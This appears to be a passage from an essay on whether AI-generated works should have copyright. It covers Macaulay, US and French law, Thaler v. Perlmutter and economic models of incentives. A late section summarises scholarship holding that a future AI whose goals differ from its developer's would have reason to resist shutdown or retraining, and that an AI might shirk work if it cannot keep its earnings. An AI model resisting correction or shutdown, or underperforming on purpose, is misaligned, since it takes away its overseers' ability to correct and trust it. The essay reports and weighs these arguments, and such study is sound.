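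In 1841 Thomas Talfourd, a lawyer and member of Parliament, proposed that copyright last for sixty years after the author's death. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay, in *A Speech Delivered in the House of Commons*, replied that copyright is a tax on readers that pays a bounty to writers. He thought the tax worth paying, but only for as long as it encouraged people to write. Samuel Johnson had died fifty-six years earlier, so under Talfourd's rule some bookseller would still have owned the copyright in his works. Macaulay doubted that this prospect would have made Johnson work any harder. He added that even if people had a natural right to property, that right would end when they died.

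The Commons rejected the bill by 45 votes to 38. Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents, records that a compromise followed in 1842, under which copyright lasted for the author's life plus seven years or for forty-two years from publication, whichever was longer. Macaulay's test of what an additional right would have changed applies no matter who or what made the work. For the lighthouse story, the question is whether the prospect of a copyright played any part in the user's decision to type one line.

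### What American courts have said about reward

Like the Statute of Anne, the US Constitution's copyright clause states a public purpose, which is to promote progress. But James Madison, defending the clause in *The Federalist*, wrote that the public good "fully coincides" with the claims of individuals, so he evidently thought authors had claims of their own.

In *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), a majority of the Supreme Court held that an author who has published a work has only the rights that Congress grants. Henry Wheaton had published reports of the Court's decisions, and his successor, Richard Peters, republished them in condensed form. Wheaton argued that he had a perpetual common-law right even if he had not completed the formalities that the statute required. American courts have followed the majority's rule ever since, so someone who believes in a natural right to a published book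 has to ask Congress to recognise it.

Lawyers often cite *Mazer v. Stein* (1954), a case about statuettes sold as lamp bases, for the incentive view. Justice Stanley Reed wrote that the Constitution's copyright clause rested on the belief that personal gain is the best way to encourage work that benefits the public. He added that people who sacrifice their days to creative work deserve a reward in proportion to it. This second argument is about desert, and he seems to have seen no conflict between it and the incentive argument.

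*Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) appears to settle that labour alone does not entitle authors to copyright. Feist had copied some of the listings in Rural's telephone directory into its own. Some lower courts had protected such compilations because of the labour that went into them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor rejected this "sweat of the brow" doctrine and wrote that copyright's primary objective is to promote progress, not to reward authors' labour. Rural's alphabetical list of subscribers lacked creativity, so anyone could copy it.

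This ruling rejects the labour version of the natural-rights view, but it doesn't clearly support the incentive view. A database can cost a great deal to compile and almost nothing to copy, so on the incentive view it may need protection much more than a holiday snapshot, which American law does protect. Rural itself needed no encouragement, because Kansas required telephone companies to publish a directory, but the rule also covers compilers who do need it. O'Connor found the creativity requirement in the words "authors" and "writings" in the Constitution. Requiring somebody to put something of their own into a work fits the personality theory better than the incentive view.

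### Authors' rights in France, the Berne Convention and human-rights law

In France an author owns a work simply by creating it. The law gives the author moral rights that never expire and economic rights that last for a limited term. The French call this system *droit d'auteur*, or author's right, and lawyers often contrast it with Anglo-American copyright.

The contrast was less sharp at first. Isaac Le Chapelier, who presented France's 1791 law on theatres, called a writer's work the most sacred and personal of all property. But he also argued that publishing a work shares it with the public, and the law ended protection five years after the author's death. Modern French law also lets investors hold rights. A company can own a "collective work," such as a dictionary, that it directs and publishes under its own name, and employers normally get the economic rights in software that their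 staff write.

Moral rights entered international law in 1928, when the members of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, added Article 6bis. It lets authors claim authorship and object to distortions that would harm their honour or reputation, even after they have sold the economic rights. In *Chapman Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit traced moral rights to a belief that artists inject their spirit into their work. The court also described the United States' reluctance to accept these rights. The country joined the convention in 1989, and Congress at first maintained that existing American law already met the requirement, a position the court noted few people found plausible.

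In 1990 Congress passed the Visual Artists Rights Act, which gives moral rights to the makers of paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and exhibition photographs, in editions of no more than 200. It excludes books, films and works made for hire, the legal category for most of what employees create in their jobs. An American company can therefore own the copyright in a painting an employee made on the job, but nobody has these moral rights in it.

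The first part of Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to take part in cultural life, enjoy the arts and share in scientific advancement. The second part gives everyone the right to protection of the moral and material interests that result from works they have authored. It treats this protection as owed to authors, whether or not it leads them to produce more. But it doesn't specify copyright as the means of protection, and the first part gives readers a claim too. Neither companies nor computer programs hold human rights under the Declaration.

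Most legal systems mix the two views. The United States officially favours incentives but gives some artists moral rights. In 1998 Congress also added twenty years to the copyright in books already written, and the Supreme Court upheld the extension in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*. France officially favours authors but lets employers own software. A country's official philosophy is therefore of little help in deciding whether a machine's work can have copyright, and judges have mostly relied on the word "author" instead.

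### Spirits, a garden and a monkey

American courts had dealt with several unusual authors before any AI case reached them. The most useful precedent concerns *The Urantia Book*, which both sides in the lawsuit believed was the work of celestial beings. These beings were said to have delivered their teachings through a patient of a Chicago psychiatrist, Dr Sadler. He and a small group of followers put questions to them, and the answers became the book. In 1990 Kristen Maaherra, a devoted reader, began giving away the full text on computer disks. When the foundation that published the book sued her, she argued that a work without human creativity could not be copyrighted.

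In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, Schroeder (1997) agreed with the principle, although she noted that the statute does not expressly require a human author. She wrote that the copyright laws were not intended to protect the creations of divine beings. But the followers had chosen the questions and had selected and arranged the answers, and her court found enough human creativity in this for copyright. A compilation copyright like this one covers the selection and arrangement, not the separate items, but it was enough to stop Maaherra because she had copied everything.

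The human contribution may have been smaller than the court supposed. In a later appeal over the same book, the Tenth Circuit (2003) described followers who corrected spelling and capital letters but did not edit or rearrange the 196 papers. If that is right, their main contribution was to ask questions, which is close to what a chatbot user does. People who write a long series of prompts could therefore cite *Urantia* in their favour, but it would be much less useful to someone who types one line and keeps the only answer.

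Judges treated other dictated works in a similar way. In 2000 a New York court upheld the copyright in a book that a woman believed a "Voice" had dictated to her, because she and two collaborators had revised her notes. In 1941 a California judge ruled against a man who said he had taken down messages from a spirit called Phylos the Thibetan. The defendant had used the messages without copying the man's style or arrangement. In both cases the judges looked for something a human being had added and did not try to find out who had really composed the words.

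In *Kelley*, Chapman Kelley sued under the Visual Artists Rights Act after Chicago's park district altered the wildflower garden he had planted in large ovals in a city park. The Seventh Circuit accepted that the garden was original but held that it could not be copyrighted, because gardens are "planted and cultivated, not authored," and because a garden changes too much to count as a fixed copy. Kelley had decided where the plants went at the start, but their growth and appearance depended mostly on natural forces.

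A user who writes a prompt and lets a model do the rest is in much the same position as the gardener. The judges thought that copyright could protect a written or drawn plan for a garden without giving its owner a right in whatever grew from it. A sufficiently creative prompt could likewise be protected without giving the user a right in the output. The comparison is limited because an AI-generated image, unlike a garden, does not change once the model has produced it. The court relied on both authorship and fixation, so it is difficult to know how it would have ruled on a garden that never changed.

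In 2011 a crested macaque in Indonesia, named in court papers as Naruto, apparently took several photographs of himself with a camera that David Slater had left unattended. Slater published them in a book that listed him as an owner of the copyright, and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued him on the monkey's behalf. In *Naruto v. Slater*, Bea (2018) held that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act because Congress did not clearly say that they could. He added that the Act's references to an author's children and widow imply that the author is human. He did not decide whether the photographs had a copyright or whether Slater owned it. According to the ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case*, Slater had already agreed to give a quarter of his future gross revenue from the photo to charities that protect the monkeys and their habitat.

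### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. When he applied to register the picture, he named the machine as its author and himself as the owner, and stated that the machine had created it autonomously. The US Copyright Office refused in 2019 and upheld its decision after two requests for reconsideration. Thaler then sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office. His lawyer was Ryan Abbott, who had co-written one of the proposals to recognise AI systems as authors.

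Thaler wanted a ruling on machine authorship and framed his application to ensure he got one. He later told the court that he had instructed and directed the machine, which might have made him the author, but the judges would not consider a claim that contradicted what he had told the Copyright Office. The case is therefore about works with no human author. A separate case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, concerns whether someone who refines an image through hundreds of prompts is its author.

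Howell (2023), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, ruled against Thaler in the district court, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright." She reasoned partly that the founders saw exclusive rights as a way to encourage individuals to create, and that "non-human actors need no incentivization," so copyright was not designed to reach them. She also relied on precedent and on the wording of earlier statutes. In 1884, in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the Supreme Court had upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde taken with a camera, then a new technology, because the photographer had decided what the picture would look like by arranging the pose, costume and light.

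In a footnote, Howell set aside the possibility of sentient non-human authors as "fun conjecture for academics," quoting Justin Hughes. Hughes also wrote that copyright would be the least of our problems if refugees from an intergalactic war arrived on Earth.

The appeals court upheld her decision on 18 March 2025 but gave different reasons. Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, based the ruling on the Copyright Act of 1976, which does not define "author." She looked at what the Act assumes about authors:

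- An author can own property, because the copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists.
- An author has a lifespan, because the length of a copyright normally depends on when the author dies.
- An author may leave a widow, widower, children or grandchildren, who inherit certain rights.
- An owner can sign a document, which the Act requires for a transfer.
- An author has a nationality and a home, which the Act mentions in its rules on unpublished works.
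- An author has intentions, because joint authors must intend to merge their contributions.

The Act also treats machines throughout as tools that people own and repair. Millett argued that the provisions make sense together only if authors are human, but she did not claim that every author must meet each of these descriptions. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote copyrighted books even though the law did not let them own the copyright.

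She found support in the Copyright Office's requirement of a human author, which dated from 1973, and in a 1978 report by a commission that Congress had set up. The commission described the computer as an inert instrument, like a camera or a typewriter, that does only what someone directs it to do. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) suggests that this description may no longer be accurate, and it plainly doesn't fit a system that can write a story from one line. But that doesn't help Thaler much, because if Congress thought of computers as typewriters in 1976, it is even less likely to have meant them when it wrote "author." The change in technology is a reason for Congress to revisit the question.

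Millett discusses incentives mainly in reply to Thaler's policy argument that the human-authorship rule would discourage creative work. She answered that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people who use AI can still get copyright in what they author. She allowed that humans might someday build machines that do respond, such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*, but she left all such questions to Congress. Her reading of the statute does not depend on her remarks about incentives. She also declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, so Congress may be free to change the rule.

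On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reasons. The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place, but it sets no precedent. The Court declines most of the cases that reach it, so a refusal does not show what the justices think of the argument. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, goes too far in writing that the Court agreed with the government and the appeals court by refusing the appeal.

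IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* summarises both sides' arguments to the justices. The government said the case concerned an image for which nobody had identified a human author. Thaler's best reply was probably that the Act's definition of a "United States work" recognises legal entities with American headquarters as authors. He also pointed to other countries, including the United Kingdom, whose laws cover computer-generated works.

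Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the appeal, describes the court as trying to preserve an appearance of legitimacy for copyright. It argues that the human authorship requirement will have little practical effect, because it only requires naming as author the person who created, operated or used the AI. That is probably right about what people will write on forms, but the person named could still lose in court if a defendant argued that the user had determined none of the expression.

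### Whether it matters that machines need no incentive

Copyright exists to encourage creation, and the people who build AI systems, run them and publish the results might need that encouragement, even though royalties can't motivate a system like the Creativity Machine. Photographers, similarly, might need an incentive even though cameras don't. The argument that AI-generated works need no copyright because machines need no incentive therefore holds only if copyright could affect no behaviour except the machine's.

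A company might generate 10,000 songs, pay people to listen to all of them, keep the best one and spend heavily on making it popular. The model would produce that song with or without copyright, but the company might not pay anyone to find it if rivals could copy the recording the next day. Millett's reply, that people can still get copyright in works they make with AI, doesn't cover this case, because the listeners who choose the song add no expression to it and so aren't its authors.

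The law treats the employer or commissioning party as the author of a work made for hire, even if that party is a corporation. Such works include what employees create in their jobs and, if the parties agree in writing, certain kinds of commissioned work. A corporation has no personal experience to express and no family to leave behind, but it still gets the copyright, usually on the grounds that it paid for the work. Congress evidently thought that a funder's incentives could matter as much as a creator's.

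Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee. Howell answered that the statute uses "his or her" for an employee and that a machine cannot agree to a contract. She added that an employer can only take over an existing copyright, and this picture had never had one. Millett noted that Congress wrote that the employer is "considered the author" rather than that the employer is the author. She took this to mean that a human must still create the work before the law transfers the author's position to the employer.

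This is a good answer to Thaler's reading of the statute. As policy, though, it isn't clear why human involvement should matter on the incentive view. A company has to recover its costs whether it pays a novelist or pays for computing and for checking a model's output. If using the model costs very little, copyright may be unnecessary, but the same reasoning would apply to a human employee's five-minute sketch. And a film that took a great deal of computing and supervision might be expensive even if no person had determined its expression.

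American judges officially reject the natural-rights view of copyright, but the human authorship requirement they apply is easier to defend on that view. An employee has a claim to what she writes, through her labour or expression, and passes it to her employer in return for a salary, whereas a machine has no claim to pass on. Believers in natural rights may be uncomfortable that the law names the employer as author and leaves the employee with nothing, not even a right to be credited, but the employer's right could still have come from her.

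In *Copyright as Property in the Post-Industrial Economy* (2011), the legal scholar Julie Cohen argued that copyright plays very little part in motivating creative people, and that its real function today is to let businesses invest in producing and distributing their work. If she is right, the fact that a machine doesn't respond to royalties tells us almost nothing about whether its output should have copyright, because many novelists hardly respond to them either. Her argument doesn't show that AI-generated works should have copyright, since we would still need to know whether it would change investors' decisions.

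One could defend Howell's ruling by saying that a legislature has to decide for whole categories of work, and that works with no human author are a sensible category to leave out. Copyright restricts what everyone else can do, so those who want more of it should have to show a benefit. Millett observed that Thaler never explained how the human-authorship rule would lead to less original work. This defense is better than the argument about machines' motives, and it may well be correct. But it depends on what people would do without copyright, and neither judge had evidence of that. Howell could consider only the Copyright Office's record, which consisted largely of Thaler's applications and the Office's refusals.

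Parliament also lacked evidence about how long copyright needed to last when it set the terms in 1710. Deazley thinks it likely that the Commons borrowed its terms of fourteen and twenty-one years from a 1624 statute on monopolies. One pamphleteer had suggested ten years, and Locke had proposed either fifty or seventy. The 1710 Act is good evidence that Parliament wanted more useful books, but it doesn't show whether a fourteen-year term produced any or whether ten years would have worked as well.

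## Economic models of when a work needs copyright

William Landes and Richard Posner set out the standard economic analysis of what a legislature needs to weigh when it sets the length and strength of copyright in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law* (1989). They built on earlier writers who were less sure that copyright was worth having. Arnold Plant doubted in 1934 that publishers needed a monopoly to produce books. Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that information does the most good when it is free to everyone, but that nobody can then recover the cost of producing it by selling it. Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in 1970 that a publisher's head start over copiers might often be reward enough.

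In Landes and Posner's model, an author writes a book if she expects her sales revenue, minus the cost of making copies, to cover the fixed cost of creating it. Stronger protection helps her by limiting copying, but it also raises the price, which keeps out some readers. Economists call the resulting loss of value deadweight loss. Stronger protection also makes the next book more expensive to write, because writers borrow from earlier writers. Beyond some point, more protection could reduce the number of new works, because the limits on borrowing would hurt authors more than the protection of their own work helped them.

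Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, starts from the same trade-off. Lutes, chief economist at the U.S. Copyright Office, edited the volume, which a group of academic economists wrote for the Office. He adds that the right amount of protection depends on technology. Photography made portraits cheaper and file sharing made music easier to copy, and each changed how much protection creators needed. Generative AI mostly changes the fixed cost of creating a work.

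### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people would read a story if it were free, nobody would pay $10 for it, and demand falls in a straight line in between. Copies cost nothing to make. With copyright, the owner earns the most by charging $5, which brings in $2,500 from 500 buyers. The other 500 people value the story at $2.50 on average but don't buy it, so the deadweight loss is $1,250.

Suppose that without copyright, the author has a head start that lets her sell to the first fifth of these readers before free copies appear, and everyone else reads the story for free. She earns 20% of the revenue, or $500, and causes 20% of the deadweight loss, or $250.

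If all 1,000 people read the story, it is worth $5,000 to them in total. Subtracting the deadweight loss and the fixed cost gives the net value to society:

| Fixed cost | Net value without copyright | Net value with copyright | Effect of copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $4,730 | $3,730 | loses $1,000 |
| $1,000 | $0 (nobody makes it) | $2,750 | gains $2,750 |
| $2,000 | $0 (nobody makes it) | $1,750 | gains $1,750 |
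| $3,000 | $0 (nobody makes it) | $0 (nobody makes it) | none |

The work therefore depends on copyright only if its fixed cost is between $500 and $2,500. A human author who needs $2,000 to write the story will write it only with copyright. Someone who can produce it with AI for $20 will do so without copyright, so protecting it only prevents some people from reading it. A $3,000 story would be worth more to readers than it cost, but its author couldn't recover that cost even with copyright, so it would need a grant or a patron.

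The lighthouse story cost much less than $20. *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) estimates that a model can write one more poem for about a cent. It concludes that such output needs no protection because there is hardly any cost to recover.

That conclusion assumes that the work finds readers. Suppose only one AI work in 50 does, and nobody can tell in advance which one. A publisher that spends $20 on each work then spends $1,000 for every success. A copier can wait to see which story sells and copy only that one, so it also avoids the cost of the 49 failures. The head start brings the publisher only $500 per success, so it won't invest without copyright. At $20 a work, copyright changes the publisher's decision when the success rate is between one in 25 and one in 125. At higher rates, the head start alone covers the cost, and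 at lower rates, even copyright isn't enough.

At a cent a story, though, generating fifty costs fifty cents. Most of the $20 would have to pay for someone's time reading the stories and advertising the promising ones. That cost could also fall if AI systems become good at predicting what people will enjoy, or if readers do the sorting themselves, as they already do for videos that strangers post online.

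A work that needs protection may not need a full copyright. A publisher with a cost of $1,000 per success would break even on a right that lasted only until 40% of the readers had arrived, and the deadweight loss would be $500 instead of $1,250. The $2,000 human story would need a right that lasted until 80% had arrived. If AI works as a group cost less per success than human ones, the example supports giving them a shorter right rather than a full copyright.

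The example also holds demand fixed, which may be its least realistic assumption. Someone who can get another lighthouse story for a cent won't pay $5 for this one. Copyright would stop people from copying this story but not from generating a different one, so the owner could charge very little. Protection would then bring in little revenue and cause little deadweight loss. The $1,000 loss applies to AI works that people specifically want and can't easily replace, such as a song that everyone else is listening to.

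### Users who generate and select

Ryan Abbott and Elizabeth Rothman, who proposed recognising AI systems as authors, also defend copyright in AI-generated works by pointing to its effects. In *The dubious utilitarian argument for granting copyright in AI-generated works*, Goold (2025) considers their two most plausible claims to be that copyright would encourage people to use AI to make and share valuable works, and that it would encourage companies to develop the technology.

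Goold answers the first claim by pointing out how easy it already is to make and distribute AI-generated works. He has never painted anything, but he has made hundreds of images with Midjourney, an image generator, and distributing them online costs practically nothing. He thinks the greater danger is that, even without copyright, people will generate so much that human creators go out of business.

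Goold also describes what people would lose if such works were protected. An AI-generated picture of Pope Francis spread widely online in 2023, and many people enjoyed it. Goold says that if someone had owned it, he would probably have gone without, partly because of the fee and partly because of the trouble of finding the owner and arranging a licence. That trouble would remain even if the owner charged only a few cents, so the example above may understate the loss for a picture that people glance at only once.

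This answer is convincing for the person who typed one line, but less so for a publisher that pays staff to read thousands of stories, because even if images are easy to make, finding good ones may still be expensive. Goold accepts that copyright would encourage some people in some situations, but he doubts that the overall increase would be significant. He says he doesn't know whether the benefits would exceed the costs, but would bet that they wouldn't.

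### Developers

Goold answers the second claim by arguing that the patent system already encourages new technology. Microsoft doesn't get the copyright in documents people write in Word as an incentive to build better word processors. Copyright in the outputs also won't stop rivals from freely using a developer's invention. And if copyright did add to the incentive, society would bear the burden of two monopolies serving the same purpose, and the two might interfere with each other.

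The comparison with Word supports his argument less than it seems to. People who write novels in Word get copyright in them, and some buy Word because they hope to sell their novels. Similarly, a design studio might pay more for an image generator if the studio could own the images, and the developer would then benefit even though it owned none of them.

Patents may also help AI developers less than Goold suggests. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google patented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic built models on a variant that the patent doesn't cover and pay Google nothing. But copyright in outputs wouldn't have helped Google either, because it would also have made rivals' models more attractive to customers.

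A better reply to Abbott and Rothman is that developers can charge for access to their models. de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024), in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, accept that unprotected output might be hard to sell, which could weaken the incentive to build the model. They add that a developer who runs the model as an online service can charge for its use, which may be incentive enough. Someone who copies the lighthouse story hasn't copied the model that wrote it. Developers have spent enormous sums on these models while the U.S. Copyright Office was refusing to register their output. The industry therefore didn't depend on copyright in that output, though copyright might still have added some incentive.

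### Publishers and studios

De Rassenfosse and his colleagues think the incentive to develop and market a work matters at least as much as the incentive to create it. A person may write a screenplay for pleasure, but a studio won't spend a large budget filming it without expecting a return. Owning the screenplay lets the studio invest in the film, and a writer who owns a screenplay can show it to studios more safely. They see both points as reasons to give AI-generated work some protection, even when it cost almost nothing to generate.

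The strength of this argument depends on what a rival could copy. If an AI system wrote the screenplay and people directed, acted in and edited the film, the film would have its own copyright. A rival could use the unprotected screenplay but would have to pay for its own cast and crew. The first studio might lose some of its audience to the second film, but it wouldn't face copies that cost nothing. The argument is stronger for model output that the publisher sells unchanged, such as the song that a company picked out of 10,000.

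De Rassenfosse and colleagues, who offer a framework without a formal model, also object to a blanket refusal to protect AI output. They argue that it makes sense only if there are few or no circumstances in which protection does more good than harm, which they consider extremely unlikely. They add that firms would respond by using AI in less useful ways just to qualify for copyright, or by hiding that they had used it, and policymakers would then find it harder to learn how people use the technology.

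The second of these points is a real drawback of the present American rule. The first compares a ban with a law that protects only the works that need it, and no legislature can write that law. The practical alternative may be to protect every AI-generated work. If some of 100 successful works from the example cost $20 and the rest cost $1,000, protecting all of them loses $1,000 of value on each cheap work and gains $2,750 on each expensive one. Protection therefore increases total value only if at least 27 of the 100 are expensive. A ban could easily be the better of these two crude rules, even though some works would benefit from protection.

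Garry Gabison argues that giving exclusive rights in AI-generated works to the machine, its creators, its owners or its operators would distort the incentives of the others, so he would leave the works in the public domain. But the same difficulty arises whenever several people contribute to a film, and they usually deal with it by contract. Users and developers of AI can do the same. Gabison's objection would be serious if such contracts were expensive to make, but they aren't expensive for a standard online service.

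### AI systems that might respond to incentives

The judges in Thaler's case assumed that today's machines don't respond to incentives. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future artificial general intelligence, which might. They define it as systems that are at least as intelligent as people and can pursue their own goals through long, complicated plans. They would let such systems make contracts, hold property and sue over wrongs done to them, as companies can.

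Salib and Goldstein's main reason is safety. Current law would treat such a system as its developer's property. If its goals differed from the company's, the developer would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. If they can make enforceable contracts, each side expects to gain from years of trade, which it would lose by attacking.

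Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that an AI system has a reason to work hard and innovate if it can keep some of what it earns and spend it on its own goals, but has a reason to do as little as possible if its owner takes everything. The paper supports this with the history of forced labour, including a study which found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39% to 86%.

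It is hard to know how well the comparison between serfs and AI systems holds. Serfs worked less for their lords partly because they were tired and had their own plots to tend. Developers can also retrain a system that shirks, though Salib and Goldstein expect this control to be costly and unreliable. The argument also concerns systems with lasting goals that money could serve, and nobody has suggested that a share of the royalties would have led the chatbot to write a better lighthouse story.

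Even an AI system that wanted money might not need copyright. Ghostwriters work for a fee and usually give up all rights in the book. An AI system with the rights to make contracts and hold property could do the same and keep the fee. Copyright would also let it stop strangers from copying the text, but neither of the two arguments for AI rights includes the claim that this is necessary.

The same two scholars argue against copyright for AI output that is cheap to produce. They imagine a customer who pays $20 a month for poems that a model writes for them alone. The subscription covers the cost, and copying hardly matters because other people would rather have their own poems. They make an exception if the best AI work turns out to be expensive. OpenAI's o3 model needed thousands of dollars of computing per question for its best result on a set of reasoning puzzles that people could solve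 for a few dollars. Prices have fallen very quickly since, but a system that ran for weeks on one novel might have a fixed cost as high as a human author's. On the incentive view, the system or its owner would then have as good a case for copyright as a human author.

### Competition with human authors

The example so far leaves out competition between AI and human works. Suppose free AI stories make people less willing to pay for a human author's story, so that the most anyone will pay falls from $10 to $7. Her best price is now $3.50, which brings in $1,750. She needs $2,000, so she doesn't write it, even with copyright.

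Copyright in AI works would do little to reduce the price competition human authors face, as long as many people can generate stories cheaply. Owning one AI story doesn't prevent anyone else from generating another, so the price of AI stories will stay close to zero whether or not they are protected. The Authors Guild fears that protection would encourage a flood of AI works, but at a cent a story, that may happen without protection.

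Denying protection to AI stories helps human authors more clearly, by giving firms a reason to hire them. In the example, an unprotected AI story earns $500 and costs $20, so a firm makes a profit of $480. A protected human story earns $2,500 and costs $2,000, for a profit of $500, so the firm makes $20 more by hiring the author. If the law protected AI stories too, the firm would make $2,480 from one and wouldn't hire her.

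The rule keeps the author in work by making the cheaper story less profitable, but it can leave society worse off. If the two stories are equally good, the AI story is worth $4,730 to society after costs and the human one only $1,750. Goldstein and Salib argue for this reason that copyright is a poor form of welfare for artists. It helps artists, they say, but does nothing for customer service workers, whose jobs AI also threatens, and it restricts access to works that could be free. They would prefer a universal basic income. Goold reports that Abbott and Rothman also think copyright is the wrong tool for addressing unemployment among human creators.

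Hiring people would be worth the extra cost if human works had some value that the price didn't reflect. In the second chapter of the volume that Lutes edited, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel suggest that human experimentation has such value, because an unexpected success occasionally opens up a new genre that others can work in. If AI produces mostly formulaic work, and its low cost drives out riskier human work, everyone who would have built on the experiments loses too. They also consider the opposite possibility, that AI will let people try out more of their unusual ideas, and they don't claim to know which is right.

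In economic models of copyright, AI-generated works must pass two tests to justify protection. First, they must be worth more than the human works they displace, since otherwise there is no reason to encourage them. Second, their fixed costs must be high enough that people wouldn't make them without protection. AI-generated songs could pass the first test but fail the second.

Displacement isn't simple to calculate either. A singer who uses an AI song instead of hiring a songwriter takes income from the songwriter, but a singer who uses one because they could never have afforded a songwriter makes a record that wouldn't otherwise exist. AI also lets human creators produce each work with less labour, but lower prices increase demand, so the number of creators who can earn a living could rise or fall. Reimers and Waldfogel note that revenue from recorded music fell by half after digital piracy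 began, but musicians kept producing new music, probably because recording and distributing it had also become cheaper.

Waldfogel also co-wrote *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* with de Rassenfosse, and Adam Jaffe contributed to both projects, so the agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. They still differ in emphasis. The paper expresses doubt about a ban on protection, whereas the chapter by Reimers and Waldfogel stresses that protection is inefficient if fixed costs are low enough.

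### A model of how the effects develop over time

*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024, revised December 2025) formally models creators and an AI company over two periods. A regulator decides how much protection AI works get compared with human ones and how much the company must pay for each human work it trains on. In each period, a creator can make one work, with or without AI, or make nothing. A work is either good, and worth 1 to consumers, or worthless.

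Creators differ in skill, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the chance that their unaided work is good. A creator who works unaided expects to gain

β*x* − *c*<sub>H</sub>

and one who uses AI expects to gain

φβ[λ*X* + (1 − λ)*x*] − *c*<sub>A</sub> − *p*.

Here β is the share of a good work's value that copyright lets its owner collect, and φ is the protection for AI works as a fraction of the protection for human ones. *X* is the quality of the AI model, and λ is how much the result depends on the model rather than the person using it. The creator's own costs are *c*<sub>H</sub> without AI and *c*<sub>A</sub> with it, and *p* is the price of the AI service. The most skilled creators work unaided, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled make nothing, though any of these groups can be empty.

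The table below shows the results of putting the values from Yang and Zhang's charts into their formulas, with training free of charge and a model of quality 0.4. The last column assumes that the company has already used up all older works and can improve its model only with the good human works from the first period.

| Protection for AI works (φ) | Work unaided | Use AI | Make nothing | Total welfare, first period | Model quality, second period |
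|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49.5% | 6.3% | 44.2% | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 26.2% | 73.8% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Raising protection from 0.2 to 0.6 increases welfare because people who would have made nothing now make something with AI. Raising it to 1 leads even the most skilled creators to use a mediocre model because it is cheaper. The works get slightly worse on average, and the model stops improving because nobody makes new human works for the company to train it on.

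If the company still has plenty of older works, the second problem disappears. Free training is then best for creators and total welfare, and so is full protection for AI works once the model is good enough. Consumers may still lose, because owners collect more of each work's value. If older works have run out, Yang and Zhang find that free training works better with weak protection for AI works, and that a moderate payment for training usually works better still. A regulator that cared only about consumers would then give AI works as little protection as possible, while one that cared about total welfare or progress in AI would give them considerably more, provided it could also set the payment.

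Yang and Zhang's finding that strong protection can maximise welfare depends partly on their leaving out deadweight loss, the main cost of protection in the Landes-Posner trade-off. In their model, total welfare is the number of good works minus the cost of making them, and copyright moves value from consumers to owners without stopping anyone from enjoying a work. Adding deadweight loss would lower the best level of protection, but nobody has worked out by how much.

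The works in the model don't compete for readers either. Human creators stop working unaided because they switch to AI, never because AI works have taken their audience. Each creator makes at most one work per period, so a flood of works can't occur in the model. Yang and Zhang mention that they leave out consumers who use AI directly, which is how the lighthouse story was made.

They also assume that competition forces the AI company to pass all its gains on to its customers. In London Business School's *To copyright or not to copyright*, Yang warns that where there is little competition, protecting AI output could mainly benefit the dominant technology firms. De Rassenfosse and colleagues think the industry may well become concentrated, because models are very expensive to train but cheap to run.

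The model is probably more informative about AI-assisted works than about the lighthouse story. In the charts, the user's skill has 40% of the weight in an AI work's quality, and someone who contributes that much may already be an author in law. For a one-line prompt, λ would be close to 1, and all users would do about equally well. The part of the model most relevant to such works is the effect on human creators, who may stop working unaided if using AI is cheap and the result gets the same protection.

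### How far AI output depends on particular works

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) examines when an AI output should count as infringing an existing work. It doesn't address whether the output should have its own copyright, but its model is relevant to the burden on later creators and to which human works AI can't replace.

Under one proposed test, an output infringes a work if the model couldn't have produced it without that work in its training data. In the simplest case, works are points in a space and a model can produce anything that lies between existing works. Suppose four novels sit on a line at positions 1, 4, 6 and 9. The model can produce anything from 1 to 9. Without the novel at 1, it could produce only what lies between 4 and 9, so outputs below 4 depend on that novel. Similarly, outputs above 6 depend on the novel at 9. Only outputs from 4 to 6 are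 permissible, because they depend on no single novel.

As people write more novels, how much of the model's output is permissible depends on how often someone writes a very unusual one. If very unusual novels are exponentially rare, each has near neighbours, and almost everything the model can produce becomes permissible. If the distribution has heavy tails, so that such novels are more common and can lie far beyond all the others, a substantial share of outputs may always depend on one particular author.

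Unusual writers matter for the experiments that Reimers and Waldfogel describe. If creative work has heavy tails, losing a few of them could harm later creators much more than losing many conventional writers, and counting how many people still write novels wouldn't reveal the harm. However, Liang and Lu assume that running a model on its own output produces nothing new, so only works from outside the model can extend what it can make. This assumption is reasonable for studying dependence on training data, but it isn't evidence that AI is unoriginal.

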